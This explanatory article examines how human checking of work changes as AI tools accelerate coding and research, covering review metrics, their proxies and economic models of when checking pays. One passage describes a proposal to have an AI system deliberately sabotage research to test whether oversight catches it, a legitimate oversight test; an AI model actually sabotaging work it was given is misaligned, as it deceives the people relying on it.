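# How expert checking changes when automated tools speed up research and production

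## What verification effort is and how it is measured

Verification is the work of finding out whether something is correct and fit for its purpose. Programmers read each other's code before it goes into a product, scientists review each other's papers, and mathematicians go through proofs line by line. Automated tools, above all AI systems that write code, analyses and prose, have made production much faster. The people who are responsible for the results can use the time saved to check each item more closely, or they can check less closely or let some items through with no human check.

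The question of how to measure verification effort is pressing now because machines produce so much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May. This is Anthropic's own count of lines of production code and excludes throwaway scripts. For programmers more broadly, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) relays a finding from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, that coding agents started over 40% of all proposed code changes there in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps from a short instruction. Neither figure measures how closely anyone checked the code, but Anthropic adds that human review has become a new bottleneck in its own work.

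### What counts as checking, and who does it

Verification effort is the time and attention people spend checking whether work is correct and fit for its purpose. It excludes production, such as typing a function, running an experiment, or instructing an AI system to write the function. It also excludes correction. If a programmer spends twenty minutes finding out why a total is wrong and then two hours rewriting the routine, only the twenty minutes count as verification. A team can spend a whole month on repairs without checking any of the work that seems fine.

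Monitoring follows the behaviour of a whole system for as long as it runs, as when an engineer watches the error alarms of a live service, whereas verification concerns a particular item and usually ends in a decision to accept it, send it back or drop it. In practice, these activities overlap. Someone who rereads a half-finished function before writing the next line is producing and checking in the same minute, so a time sheet cannot record the two separately.

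"Fit for its purpose" covers more than "correct". A program can follow an instruction exactly and still be unfit for its purpose because the instruction left something out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists misunderstood and badly specified requirements among the flaws that researchers risk letting in when they do not read AI output carefully. Comparing the code with the instruction will not expose a bad instruction, so the checker has to know what the work is for.

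Who does the checking also matters. Own checking is checking by the person who produced the work or directed the tool. A programmer who reads a coding agent's code is doing own checking, though it may feel like reviewing somebody else's code, because the programmer chose the task, worded the instruction and brings the same assumptions to the result. Independent review is checking by anyone else, such as a colleague or a journal referee, before the work is accepted.

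Users and replicators keep checking work after it is accepted. A customer runs into a bug, or a second laboratory repeats an experiment and gets a different answer. These late checks can be the most thorough because they put the work to actual use, but the effort falls on people who had no part in making it, and hardly anyone records their hours.

### Code review, refereeing and tests

Most software teams check code through pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program that the author submits for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The hosting site displays the old and new lines side by side. In code review, a colleague reads the changes, comments on particular lines, asks for alterations, and then approves or rejects the request. Bodkin and colleagues note that the main difficulty reviewers report is understanding the change, which is why a reviewer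 who does the job properly learns the code as well as vetting it. If a merged change turns out to be harmful, the team can revert it by making another change that undoes it.

Many teams now also run an AI reviewer, a system that examines work and comments on it or approves it. At Anthropic, one reads every proposed change before it can merge. Verification effort here means only time spent by people, so it includes the minutes a programmer spends weighing the AI reviewer's comments but not the AI's own reading.

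An automated test is a small program that runs part of a larger one on a known input and compares the output with the answer its author expects. A test for a tax calculator might feed in an income of 30,000 and look for the right tax. Somebody has to write the test, and that is verification effort, but from then on it can run at every change for no human time at all. It covers only the cases that its author thought of. When one AI system writes both the program and the test, a single misreading of the task can end up in both, and the test will pass. (A formal proof, in which a program can check every step, leaves people a different job, that of making sure the statement proved is the one they meant.)

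Peer review is the closest equivalent to code review in the sciences. A journal or conference editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, and each returns a referee report that lists errors and doubts, asks for changes and recommends acceptance or rejection. Referees mostly work from the text. Few rerun the analysis and almost none repeat the experiment, so a paper that has passed peer review may have had anything from an hour's reading to a week's work.

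### Five measures

"More checking" can mean at least five things.

- Coverage is the share of items that get any human check.
- Depth is the human effort spent on an item that someone does check, most simply in minutes.
- Total effort is all the hours that people spend on checking in a given period.
- The share of working time is total effort divided by all the hours those people work.
- The detection rate is the share of the errors present that checking finds.

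An identity ties the first three together:

total effort = items × coverage × depth

where depth is the average over the items that people check. Take an invented team that makes 100 items a month, checks all of them and spends an hour on each. It then adopts a tool and makes 300 items a month. It checks 70% of them, for half an hour each. Suppose that the team works 800 hours a month in both periods.

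| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Items a month | 100 | 300 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Depth | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total effort | 100 hours | 105 hours |
| Effort per item produced | 60 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Share of working time | 12.5% | 13.1% |

Total checking effort can rise even as the effort spent on each item falls. In the hypothetical team, the number of items tripled, coverage fell to 0.7 of its old level and depth fell to 0.5. Total effort therefore rose by 5% (3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.05), from 100 hours to 105, while the average effort per item fell to about a third of its old level. Checking every item to the old standard would take 300 hours, well over a third of the team's month. The share of working time spent on checking can also fall while the total rises. If the team had hired and now worked 1,000 hours a month, its 105 hours would be 10.5% of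 its time, down from 12.5%. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured a divergence of this kind in a real company's code review.

The identity describes the effort people put into checking, so it leaves out the detection rate, which is the share of errors they find. Some further made-up numbers show how much that rate matters. Suppose each item contains one error on average, and an hour's check finds 80% of the errors in an item while a half-hour check finds 60%. Before the tool, checking finds 80 of 100 errors and 20 get through. With the tool there are 300 errors, of which 210 are in items that someone checks. The team finds 60% of those, or 126, so the detection rate over all the work drops from 80% to 42%, and 174 errors get through.

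If a better tool made half as many errors per item, 87 errors would get through, still more than four times the old number. The tool would have to make only about one error in every three items for the average item to go out with as few errors as before. Less checking per item therefore does not necessarily mean worse work, but effort figures alone are not enough to tell, because the result also depends on the tool's error rate.

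Detection is also the hardest of the five to measure, because nobody has a list of the errors that everyone missed. One approach is to plant errors and count how many the checkers find. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Chan and colleagues, in which an organisation directs an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether the usual oversight catches it. Chan and colleagues also suggest looking at defects discovered later and checking how much human and automated review each had received. This method uses real errors, but it only works once they have been discovered.

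### What the usual proxies miss

Almost nobody records attention directly. Researchers work from the traces that checking leaves in databases, and each kind of trace has its own faults.

Approvals are the easiest to count. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, writes that 75% of new code at Google is "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Taken at face value, this figure describes coverage. It doesn't show how thoroughly the code was checked, or whether the engineer who approved it had also directed the tool. Research by He and colleagues separates reviews that contain a comment written by a person from silent approvals, in which a person approves a pull request without writing anything. The split is useful, but a silent approval could come from a reviewer who never read the code or from one who read it for an hour and found nothing to object to.

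Even coverage depends on how the researcher counts. Bodkin and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed if at least one human other than the author formally reviewed it, and they include only requests merged within eight weeks. This excludes requests that reviewers rejected, perhaps after long scrutiny. A few accounts that submit hundreds of automated changes can also lower the average while the typical programmer's work gets as much review as before, so the paper reports separately on accounts with 300 or more merged requests in any one quarter.

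Raw comment counts can overstate how much people discussed a change, because machines write many of the comments. In the company that He and colleagues studied, automated accounts produced about 38% of the review records, and review bots wrote about half of all comments. Human comments are also an ambiguous measure of depth, because a muddled change draws more of them than a clean one and some reviewers write more than others. Bodkin and colleagues divide the number of inline human comments by the number of lines changed, and count at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request so that one long argument cannot dominate. But if AI tools write wordier code, comments per thousand lines will fall even when reviewers behave as before.

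Review time is usually elapsed time. He and colleagues measure it from the first human review until the request is merged or closed. Suppose a reviewer reads a change for ten minutes on Friday and posts a comment at 5 p.m., and the author merges the change at 9 a.m. on Monday. The recorded review time is 64 hours, which excludes the ten minutes of reading because the clock starts when the comment is posted. A longer review time may mean closer reading or a longer queue.

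Reverts are a proxy for errors that checking missed, so they give a rough, inverse measure of detection. They count only errors that somebody noticed and thought bad enough to undo. A fault repaired with a new change leaves no revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also warn that the share of changes reverted can fall as the number of changes grows. If a team goes from 4 reverts in 100 changes to 8 in 300, the share falls from 4% to under 3%, even though the number of bad changes it had to undo has doubled. Finding a fault in merged code also takes checking, so reverts may fall just because users and colleagues look less.

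Asking people how much they check avoids relying on databases, but the answers depend on memory and can be distorted by pride. Anthropic expects its employees' estimates of how much more they produce with AI to be too high, partly because respondents may not have thought through the biases in their answers. People's estimates of their own diligence seem unlikely to be more accurate. Still, surveys and interviews are often the only source on how much people check their own work, since most of that checking happens before they submit anything. If programmers began to read an agent's code carefully before submitting it, and their colleagues then reviewed it lightly, the review records would show a decline in checking even though the work had only moved to an earlier stage.

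Bodkin and colleagues suggest looking for that missing effort in transcripts of people's sessions with AI agents, which could show how often and how long a person inspected the output, and whether they questioned or redirected it. They offer these measures only as prompts for investigation, because steady figures are not evidence that people understand the work, and a change in the figures does not prove that they have stopped understanding it. Most of the measures need data that only the employer holds, and nobody has piloted them.

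## Whether time saved on production goes into checking

The simplest reason to expect faster tools to increase checking is that they leave people with spare time. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) formalize this idea in *O-Ring Automation*, using a model in which a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, all of which the product needs. When machines take over some tasks, the worker divides the same time among the rest and does each of them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

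Their subject is jobs and wages. Applied to checking, the argument has five premises:

1. The quality of an item equals the qualities of all the tasks behind it, multiplied together.
2. The worker has a fixed number of hours.
3. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed hours on the tasks that remain.
4. A task turns out better when the worker spends longer on it.
5. Checking is one of the tasks that remain.

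If all five hold, each item should get a longer and better check.

### Ten hours and five tasks

When the qualities are multiplied, one bad task can spoil the whole item. If four tasks are perfect and the fifth is half as good, the average quality is 0.9 but the multiplied quality is 0.5. The economist Michael Kremer introduced this kind of model in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

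Suppose an analyst has ten hours to produce a report and splits them equally between framing the question, collecting data, running the analysis, writing the text and checking the result. Let the quality of a task that gets h hours be h/(h + 0.5), an invented formula in which extra time always helps, but by less and less. Each task gets two hours, so its quality is 0.8. The quality of the whole report is the five task qualities multiplied together, which is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

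Now a machine collects the data, runs the analysis and writes the text. The analyst has five hours for framing the question and five for checking, and the quality of each rises to 0.91. If the machine does its three tasks as well as the analyst did, the report's quality rises to 0.42. The report still improves if the machine is slightly worse than the analyst, reaching 0.35 when the machine's quality is 0.75 per task. At 0.7 per task, the report's quality drops to 0.28, below where it started. Checking now takes five hours instead of two, or 50% of the analyst's time instead of 20%.

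Better machines strengthen the effect because this model multiplies the quality of the check by the quality of everything else. The combined quality of the other four tasks was 0.41 without the machine. If the machine works at 0.95 per task, it rises to 0.78, so the same improvement in the check adds almost twice as much. Gans and Goldfarb use the same mechanism to explain why workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job.

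### Remaining tasks other than checking

People who save time on production may spend it on other parts of their job rather than on checking. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation, a radiologist who hands over routine triage and spends longer on diagnosis, and a lawyer who gives up document review and takes more care over strategy. None of them uses the time to check the machine's work. The lawyer may argue the case better while nobody checks the machine's document review.

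Checking for errors also fits the multiplication badly. A better machine leaves fewer errors to find, which makes a good check less valuable, the opposite of the O-ring result. If production leaves an error in 20% of items, raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% cuts the share of items that go out with an error from 8% to 4%. If production leaves an error in only 5% of items, the same improvement cuts that share from 2% to 1%. The O-ring logic works better for checking whether an analysis answers the right question. Someone still has to check this when the analysis is flawless, and the answer matters more when the analysis is good enough to use.

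Employers can also remove checks from the job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can perform. In the model, a person must check the output of any AI step that stands alone, but when AI performs several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. For example, a data scientist defines a business question, lets AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then checks the report before presenting it. Nobody checks the data or the analysis separately. A chain of AI steps therefore needs only one check, however long it is, and a human step in the middle would add another.

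How much checking this saves depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose each check takes 30 minutes and the AI redoes any work that fails a check until it passes. If each of three steps has a 95% chance of success, checking every step takes about 95 minutes on average, and checking only the final output takes about 35. If the chance is 50%, checking every step takes an average of 180 minutes and checking only the final output takes 240, because all three steps rarely succeed in the same attempt. An employer therefore has a reason to drop the intermediate checks if the tool is reliable and to keep them if it isn't, even when producing no more items than before.

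This result depends on the generous assumption by Demirer and colleagues that a report is equally easy to check whether AI did one of the earlier steps or all of them. In practice, a reader who doubts a figure may have to trace it back through an analysis and a dataset that nobody has looked at. Their evidence is also indirect. They find that the steps people hand to AI are next to each other far more often than by chance, as one would expect from chaining, but their data don't include how long anyone spends checking.

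People's preferences matter too. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to get through documentation, support tickets and routine debugging faster, and then spends the time refining a tool that the engineer enjoys working on. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, he shows why an employer may struggle to prevent this. The employer can pay for a minimum amount of time on each task, but a minimum cannot stop workers from adding time to the tasks they like. Payroll records would look the same whether the engineer polished the tool or read the AI's code. Gans wants researchers to record how long people spend on each task before and after they adopt AI. (MIT has disowned a student's paper that claimed to have found materials scientists moving their time from generating ideas to judging them.)

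### When the worker chooses how many items to make

Checking per item can fall even if all five premises are true, because the argument also depends on the number of items staying the same. The analyst with the machine still spent ten hours on one report, but could have written two or three in that time.

A small model shows what happens when the worker is free to choose. Let T be the hours it takes to produce an item, t the hours the worker then spends checking it, and v(t) the expected value of an item after t hours of checking. Each item takes T + t hours in all, so the worker creates value at the rate of

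v(t) / (T + t)

per hour. To find the amount of checking that makes this rate as high as possible, take its derivative with respect to t and set it to zero. This gives

v′(t) × (T + t) = v(t), or equivalently v′(t) = v(t) / (T + t).

The left side of the second form, v′(t), is the value per hour of checking the current item a little longer. The right side is the value that an average hour of work produces. The worker should keep checking only while the left side is larger. Faster production makes the average hour more valuable, so if checking has diminishing returns, the worker should stop sooner, and t falls when T falls.

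Biologists know this condition as the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976 to describe how animals forage. Food comes in patches, and the longer an animal feeds in one patch, the more slowly it gains food there. The animal does best if it leaves when its rate of gain in the patch has dropped to the average for the whole habitat, counting travel time. When patches are closer together, it should leave each one sooner. Production time corresponds to travel and checking to feeding, so faster production reduces the best amount of time to spend checking each piece of work.

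For a long time, support for that last prediction was mostly graphical and covered only habitats where all patches are alike. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013) proved it in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* for patches of different kinds, and also for animals that use energy to travel. A shorter journey to one kind of patch makes it worth leaving every kind sooner. The same should hold for a worker whose items arrive in a random mix. If a tool speeds up only the routine items, the worker has a reason to spend less time checking the difficult ones as well.

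Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that 20% of items contain an error before checking. An item is worth 1, and an error that gets through costs 10. The chance that an error survives t hours of checking is e^(−t), so one hour finds 63% of errors and two hours find 86%. The expected value of an item is then

v(t) = 1 − 0.2 × 10 × e^(−t) = 1 − 2e^(−t)

and the condition for the best amount of checking becomes e^t = 2(T + t + 1). The table gives the solutions for an item that takes a working day to produce, one that takes an hour and one that takes no time at all.

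| | T = 8 hours | T = 1 hour | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking per item | 3.2 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Items in a 40-hour week | 3.6 | 12.9 | 23.8 |
| Total checking in a week | 11.4 hours | 27.1 hours | 40 hours |
| Checking's share of working time | 29% | 68% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 96% | 88% | 81% |
| Missed errors in a week | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Value created in a week, after losses | 3.3 | 9.7 | 14.9 |

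The worker checks every item in all three cases. Total checking time more than triples and fills the whole week, while the depth of each check falls by almost half. In a survey, this worker would truthfully report spending more time checking than before, even though missed errors rise from about one every eight months to almost one a week.

In the model, the worker is right to accept those errors, because the value created each week rises more than fourfold even after subtracting the losses. That conclusion is right only if the worker or the employer bears the full loss from a missed error. If customers bear part of it, the worker will check less than would be best for everyone.

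The model is an illustration, and its simplifications affect the results. It assumes that the twentieth item of the week is worth as much as the first, that the worker doesn't tire, and that repairing an error takes no time. It also assumes a 20% error rate for every tool. If the tool that cut production from eight hours to one also doubled the error rate to 40%, the best check would take 3.0 hours, hardly less than the original 3.2. If it halved the error rate to 10%, the best check would take 1.1 hours. Faster production and fewer errors both shorten the best check, so a tool that is faster but makes more errors can leave checking time per item almost unchanged.

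### When production takes almost no time

In the last column of the table, the worker checks items full-time. Checking is still worthwhile there because an unchecked item has an expected value of 1 − 2 = −1, and the worker has to check it for about 42 minutes to break even. Producing items faster and releasing them unchecked would only increase the expected loss.

If an unchecked item is worth having on average, faster production can make it best not to check at all. If the loss from a missed error is 4 instead of 10 and everything else stays the same, an unchecked item is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The worker should then check each item for 2.2 hours when production takes eight hours, for about 50 minutes when it takes one hour, and not at all when it takes 15 minutes or less. At that speed, even the first minute of checking, which is the most productive, adds less value than a minute spent making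 more items.

In this case, when production takes an hour, the worker turns out 22 items a week and misses about two errors. When it takes 15 minutes, the worker turns out 160 items a week and misses 32 errors, but the week's work is still worth more than twice as much as before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar pressure on firms that use AI agents, where the cost of automation falls much faster than the cost of human checking and firms deploy unverified work rather than slow down.

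As production time approaches zero, the decision to check depends on whether people would rather have an unchecked item than none. A restaurant might use unread AI drafts for a menu description, because a bad one does little harm, but a hospital would not accept unread dosage calculations, however quickly they arrived.

### Depth or volume

Freed time is most likely to go into more thorough checking when nobody wants more items. A company needs one set of annual accounts, however fast its accountants can draft them. In the model, an employer who wants the original 3.6 items a week has 11.2 working hours for each. If production falls from eight hours to one, up to 10.2 hours are free for checking. The worker would probably not use them all, because the original check found 96% of errors and a perfect one would add only 0.08 to the value of an item. The worker could go home early instead, or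 the employer could employ fewer people. Gans raises this last possibility for lawyers, who may have less legal work to do if AI automates most of their job. When demand is fixed, then, the freed time can go into checking only if the employer keeps the staff.

If demand responds to price, cheaper production brings in more customers, and the time saved goes into producing more. Gans lists questions that anyone forecasting AI's effect on a job should answer, including how elastic demand is and whether freed attention improves quality at all.

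High stakes also favour longer checking, but only when the loss from an error is large compared with the value of a good item. Calcagno and colleagues show that multiplying all the gains in a habitat by the same number leaves the best time in each patch unchanged. Likewise, if good items become ten times as valuable and missed errors ten times as harmful, the worker in the model should check for as long as before. When only the loss from errors rises, the best checking time becomes longer and depends less on the speed of production. The next table gives the best checking time per item for three sizes of loss.

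| Loss from a missed error | T = 8 hours | T = 1 hour | T = 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 hours | 0.8 hours | none |
| 10 | 3.2 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 100 | 5.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 4.8 hours |

With a loss of 100, making production 32 times as fast shortens the check by only about a sixth.

Requiring every check to meet a fixed standard would preserve depth, but coverage, the share of output that gets checked, could fall instead. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models this case. Faster production creates more items to check, but the number of people able to judge them cannot grow immediately, so their capacity limits coverage. If the worker in the model still had only the original 11.4 hours a week for checking and each item took 3.2 hours, an output of 12.9 items would mean 28% coverage. If software could do half of each check, coverage would rise to 55%. The paper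 adds that lower coverage does not imply that AI-generated work is less reliable or that complaints and retractions will rise.

Output targets push workers to spend saved time on producing more items, and can leave less time for checking than the workers would choose. Suppose an employer tells a worker to double output from 3.6 items a week to 7.1. The worker now has 5.6 hours to produce and check each item. Keeping the original 3.2-hour check would leave 2.4 hours for production, 70% less than the original eight. Halving production time would not be enough, because the check would still take 3.2 hours. If the tool only cuts production time to five hours, 36 minutes are left for checking. The worker can still double output, but a check of that length finds 45% of errors, and the losses from missed errors slightly exceed the value of the average item.

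## When a check is worth its cost, and to whom

A more reliable tool, like a faster one, gives people a reason to check less. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality control, gave manufacturers a rule for when a check is worth its cost in his book *Out of the Crisis*. A company that buys parts should inspect either all of them or none. It should inspect all of them if the share of defective parts is above

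cost of inspecting one part / cost of letting one defective part through

and none if the share is below it.

Suppose a check costs $1 and catches any error, and a missed error costs $20. Checking an item then saves money on average only if the chance of an error is above 1/20, or 5%. If a tool makes an error in 8% of items, checking 1,000 items costs $1,000, while leaving them unchecked lets through 80 errors that cost $1,600, so it is cheaper to check them all. If a new version makes an error in only 4% of items, leaving all 1,000 unchecked costs $800, so it is cheapest to check none. Checking half of them would cost $500 for the checks and $400 for the missed errors, or $900 in total. Halving the tool's error rate therefore raises the number of errors that get through from 0 to 40, because checking no longer saves money.

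SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing every circuit was worthwhile only if more than 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were bad, but the company tested them all, which wasted almost $18 on each set of 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the threshold was 0.05%. An error rate of 0.1% was therefore high enough to justify checking every transaction.

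The rule depends on four assumptions: the company considers one kind of part at a time, it tests the final product, the product passes that test exactly when the part is good, and replacement parts are available. A missed defect therefore leads to a repair inside the company and never reaches a customer. An AI-written report may get no final test, and the loss from a missed error is then the harm it does to the people who rely on the report. The threshold also depends on inspection finding every defect. If a check finds only 80% of errors, it saves 16 per faulty item instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 6.25%.

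The error rate also has to be stable. Even under what Deming calls "no inspection", a company samples enough parts to know that the supplier's process hasn't changed. Suppose a check costs 1, a missed error costs 20, and a tool's error rate averages 3% but is 1% in nine batches out of ten and 21% in the tenth. A company that applied the rule to the average would check nothing and lose 60 per 100 items. If it could tell which batches were bad and check only those, it would lose 28, including the cost of the checks.

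### A worker who chooses how much to check

In Deming's analysis, the company pays for the inspection and also suffers the loss from errors. In an office, the worker usually does the checking and the employer bears most of the loss. Suppose an error causes a loss 20 times as large as the effort of checking one item. Checking is then worthwhile for the employer when the error rate is above 5%. If the worker bears only a fifth of the loss, the worker's threshold is 25%. When a tool's error rate is between 5% and 25%, the employer wants every item checked and the worker would rather check none.

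*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more fully. A worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task to an AI system, and s, the effort put into checking the AI's output. Both range from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error redoes the task from scratch.

Let H be the probability that the worker gets the task right alone, A the probability that the AI does, and φ(s) the share of the AI's errors that the worker finds with effort s. The probability that the task ends in success is then

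P = (1 − d)H + dA + d(1 − A)φ(s)H.

The three terms cover work done by hand, AI output that was right from the start, and AI errors that the worker finds and repairs. The detection function φ is concave, meaning that each extra bit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. If C is the cost to the worker of doing the task by hand, checking costs s and running the AI is free, the expected cost is

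(1 − d)C + d[s + (1 − A)φ(s)C].

The worker and the institution both weigh success against cost, but in different proportions. In the paper's default example, the worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and bears the whole cost. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and bears only 0.3 of the cost, for example through higher pay for a heavier workload. Getting the task right rather than wrong is therefore worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution.

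Workers differ in execution efficiency (β) and verification reliability (α). A higher β lowers the cost of doing the task by hand, C = 5(1 − β). A higher α raises the share of errors a worker finds with a given effort s, φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). By default, the worker succeeds alone 75% of the time and the AI 65%. All of these numbers are illustrative.

### Where the worker stops checking

Take a worker with α = 0.5 and β = 0.5. Doing the task by hand costs 2.5, so finding an AI error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker. To the institution it is worth 26 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 18.75. For this worker, a small first amount of effort s finds roughly a share s of the AI's errors. That effort pays for the worker only if

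(1 − A) × 8 > 1,

which means that the AI must be wrong more than 12.5% of the time. The institution bears only 0.3 of the effort, so for it the condition is

(1 − A) × 18.75 > 0.3,

which holds whenever the AI is wrong more than 1.6% of the time. The worker stops checking once the AI is right 87.5% of the time, whereas the institution would like some checking until the AI is right 98.4% of the time. Each threshold is a version of Deming's ratio, the cost of a check divided by what it saves.

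Unlike Deming's company, this worker doesn't go straight from full checking to none. Effort falls gradually as the AI improves, as the next table shows. (The paper's printed formula for the best effort omits a factor of 2, so the figures here come from the payoffs and the detection function that it states.)

| AI is right | Worker's effort | AI errors the worker finds | Effort the institution would choose | Tasks that fail |
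|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.67 | 40% | 1 | 24% |
| 75% | 0.41 | 29% | 1 | 20% |
| 85% | 0.10 | 9% | 1 | 14% |
| 90% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 0.77 | 5% |
| 99% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1% |

Fewer tasks fail in each row than in the one above, even though the worker checks less, because the AI improves faster than the checking declines. Still, when the AI is right 90% of the time, full effort from the worker would cut failures from 10% to just over 6%. That would raise the institution's payoff by about 0.64 but lower the worker's by 0.6, so a worker who considers only their own payoff will not make the full effort.

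Badly checked AI output also makes work for judges, teachers, clients and others who have to correct or reject it (*AI Debt*, 2026). If the institution ignores that work, even its 98.4% threshold is too low.

### Sudden changes in delegation

Whether to delegate at all is a sharper decision than how hard to check. For any given effort, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d. Compared with doing everything by hand, delegating adds d times the following amount:

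(1 − A)(14H − C)φ(s) − s − 14(H − A) + C.

The first two terms are the net benefit of checking. The last two are the net benefit of delegating without checking, which saves the work of doing the task but leads to fewer successes if the AI is worse than the worker. The worker should always delegate if the whole expression is positive at the best level of effort, and never delegate if it is negative. A tiny change in ability can therefore flip d from 0 to 1.

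For example, doing the task by hand costs a fast worker with β = 0.8 only 1. Delegating without checking would save that 1 but lose 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 from extra failures, leaving the worker 0.4 worse off. Delegation is therefore worthwhile only if checking adds more than 0.4, which depends on α. The worker does everything by hand until α reaches about 0.35, and just past that point delegates every task and checks each one with effort of about 0.75.

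After the switch, the worker finds only about 35% of the AI's errors, so the success rate drops from 75% to about 74% and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.0. The payoff returns to 7.2 when α reaches about 0.39. In the narrow range between the switch and that point, a worker who has become better at checking produces less value for the institution than before.

The losses are larger among workers who find checking hard. The next table compares four workers when the AI is right 65% of the time. In each pair of payoffs, the first is without AI and the second is with it.

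| β | α | Best choice for the worker | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Delegate without checking | 2.0 → 3.1 | 6.75 → 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Delegate and check | 2.0 → 3.6 | 6.75 → 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Work by hand | 3.5 → 3.5 | 7.2 → 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Delegate and check | 0.5 → 3.4 | 6.3 → 6.9 |

All the workers in the table understand the tool and decide carefully whether to check its output. The worker in the first row does better by not checking, which leaves the institution worse off. Huang and colleagues also set a minimum payoff of 6.4, below which the institution regards a worker as unqualified. AI moves the first worker below that minimum and moves the last worker, who is slow at the task but fairly good at finding errors, above it.

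A better AI can leave the institution worse off. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The worker in the third row, who used to do everything by hand, now gains 0.3 by delegating but still finds checking too unproductive to be worth doing. The worker therefore delegates without checking, and the institution's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2. The payoff doesn't recover until the AI's success rate reaches about 74%.

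In Huang and colleagues' model, the decision to delegate changes abruptly, but in their default example a worker who already delegates goes smoothly from no checking to some checking as α rises. The paper nevertheless describes the moves between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation as abrupt. Checking effort can also jump if a little checking finds almost nothing. For example, a reviewer who has to read a whole program before any fault in it makes sense can either spend an hour on it or skip the check, because five minutes would be wasted. When Huang and colleagues replace their detection function with one of this shape, effort jumps from zero to a substantial level.

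Another version of the analysis lets workers delegate part of the work, at a growing cost. The switch then becomes gradual, with some workers delegating only a share of their tasks. Workers who are bad at finding errors still delegate without checking, even when this harms the institution. The conflict of interest is therefore a more robust result than the sudden switch.

### Rewards for visible output

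The worker in this model gains from being right, but many employers reward more visible output. Fahn and Li, two economists at the University of Hong Kong, argue that organisations judge people on the documents, slides and analyses they deliver, while checking is slow, costly and mostly invisible. Polish used to be a rough sign that somebody had worked on a document. AI makes polish easy to produce, so a manager can no longer tell from the look of a report whether anyone has checked it. They conclude that checking will be "systematically underprovided".

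Huang and colleagues' model can show how much this might matter. Suppose half of the worker's reward for success now comes from delivering something, whether or not it is correct, so that a correct result is worth only 7 more to the worker than a wrong one, instead of 14. For the worker with α = β = 0.5, finding an error is then worth 2.75 instead of 8, and the worker stops checking once the AI is right about 64% of the time rather than 87.5%. If correctness had no effect on the reward, checking would never be worth any effort.

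Fahn and Li make their argument without data of their own. Their main example is a 237-page report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The report contained apparent AI errors, including citations of papers that do not exist, and in October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee. The example shows that unchecked work can get through a large firm, but it can't show that such work has become more common or that the firm's system of rewards was the cause.

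Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) use a formal model in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* to examine whether an employer would fix the problem by paying for careful work. The employer can't observe effort and can only pay for good results. The model also assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for both careful and passable work, but reduces it more for passable work. For example, *The Incentive Reset* (2026), from CAMO, a research centre at the same university, describes a consulting analyst's job in which a credible market report once took days and a passable one now takes an afternoon with AI. Making sure the report is right may take nearly as long as before.

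Here is an invented example that fits their assumptions. Careful work costs the worker 4 and always succeeds. Passable work costs 2 and succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 10 to the firm, which pays x for each success and nothing for a failure. The worker will be careful only if

x − 4 ≥ 0.6x − 2,

so the firm must pay at least 5. AI then cuts the cost of careful work to 3 and of passable work to 0.5. The condition becomes x − 3 ≥ 0.6x − 0.5, and the firm must now pay at least 6.25. Care has become easier, yet the firm has to pay more for it because coasting has become easier still.

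If the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the firm can get passable work by paying just enough to cover the worker's cost. Before AI, careful work earns the firm 5 and passable work earns it 4, so the firm pays for careful work. With AI, careful work earns it 3.75 and passable work earns it 5.5, so it stops paying for careful work. The total value to both sides falls from 6 to 5.5, although careful work with AI would have brought the total to 7.

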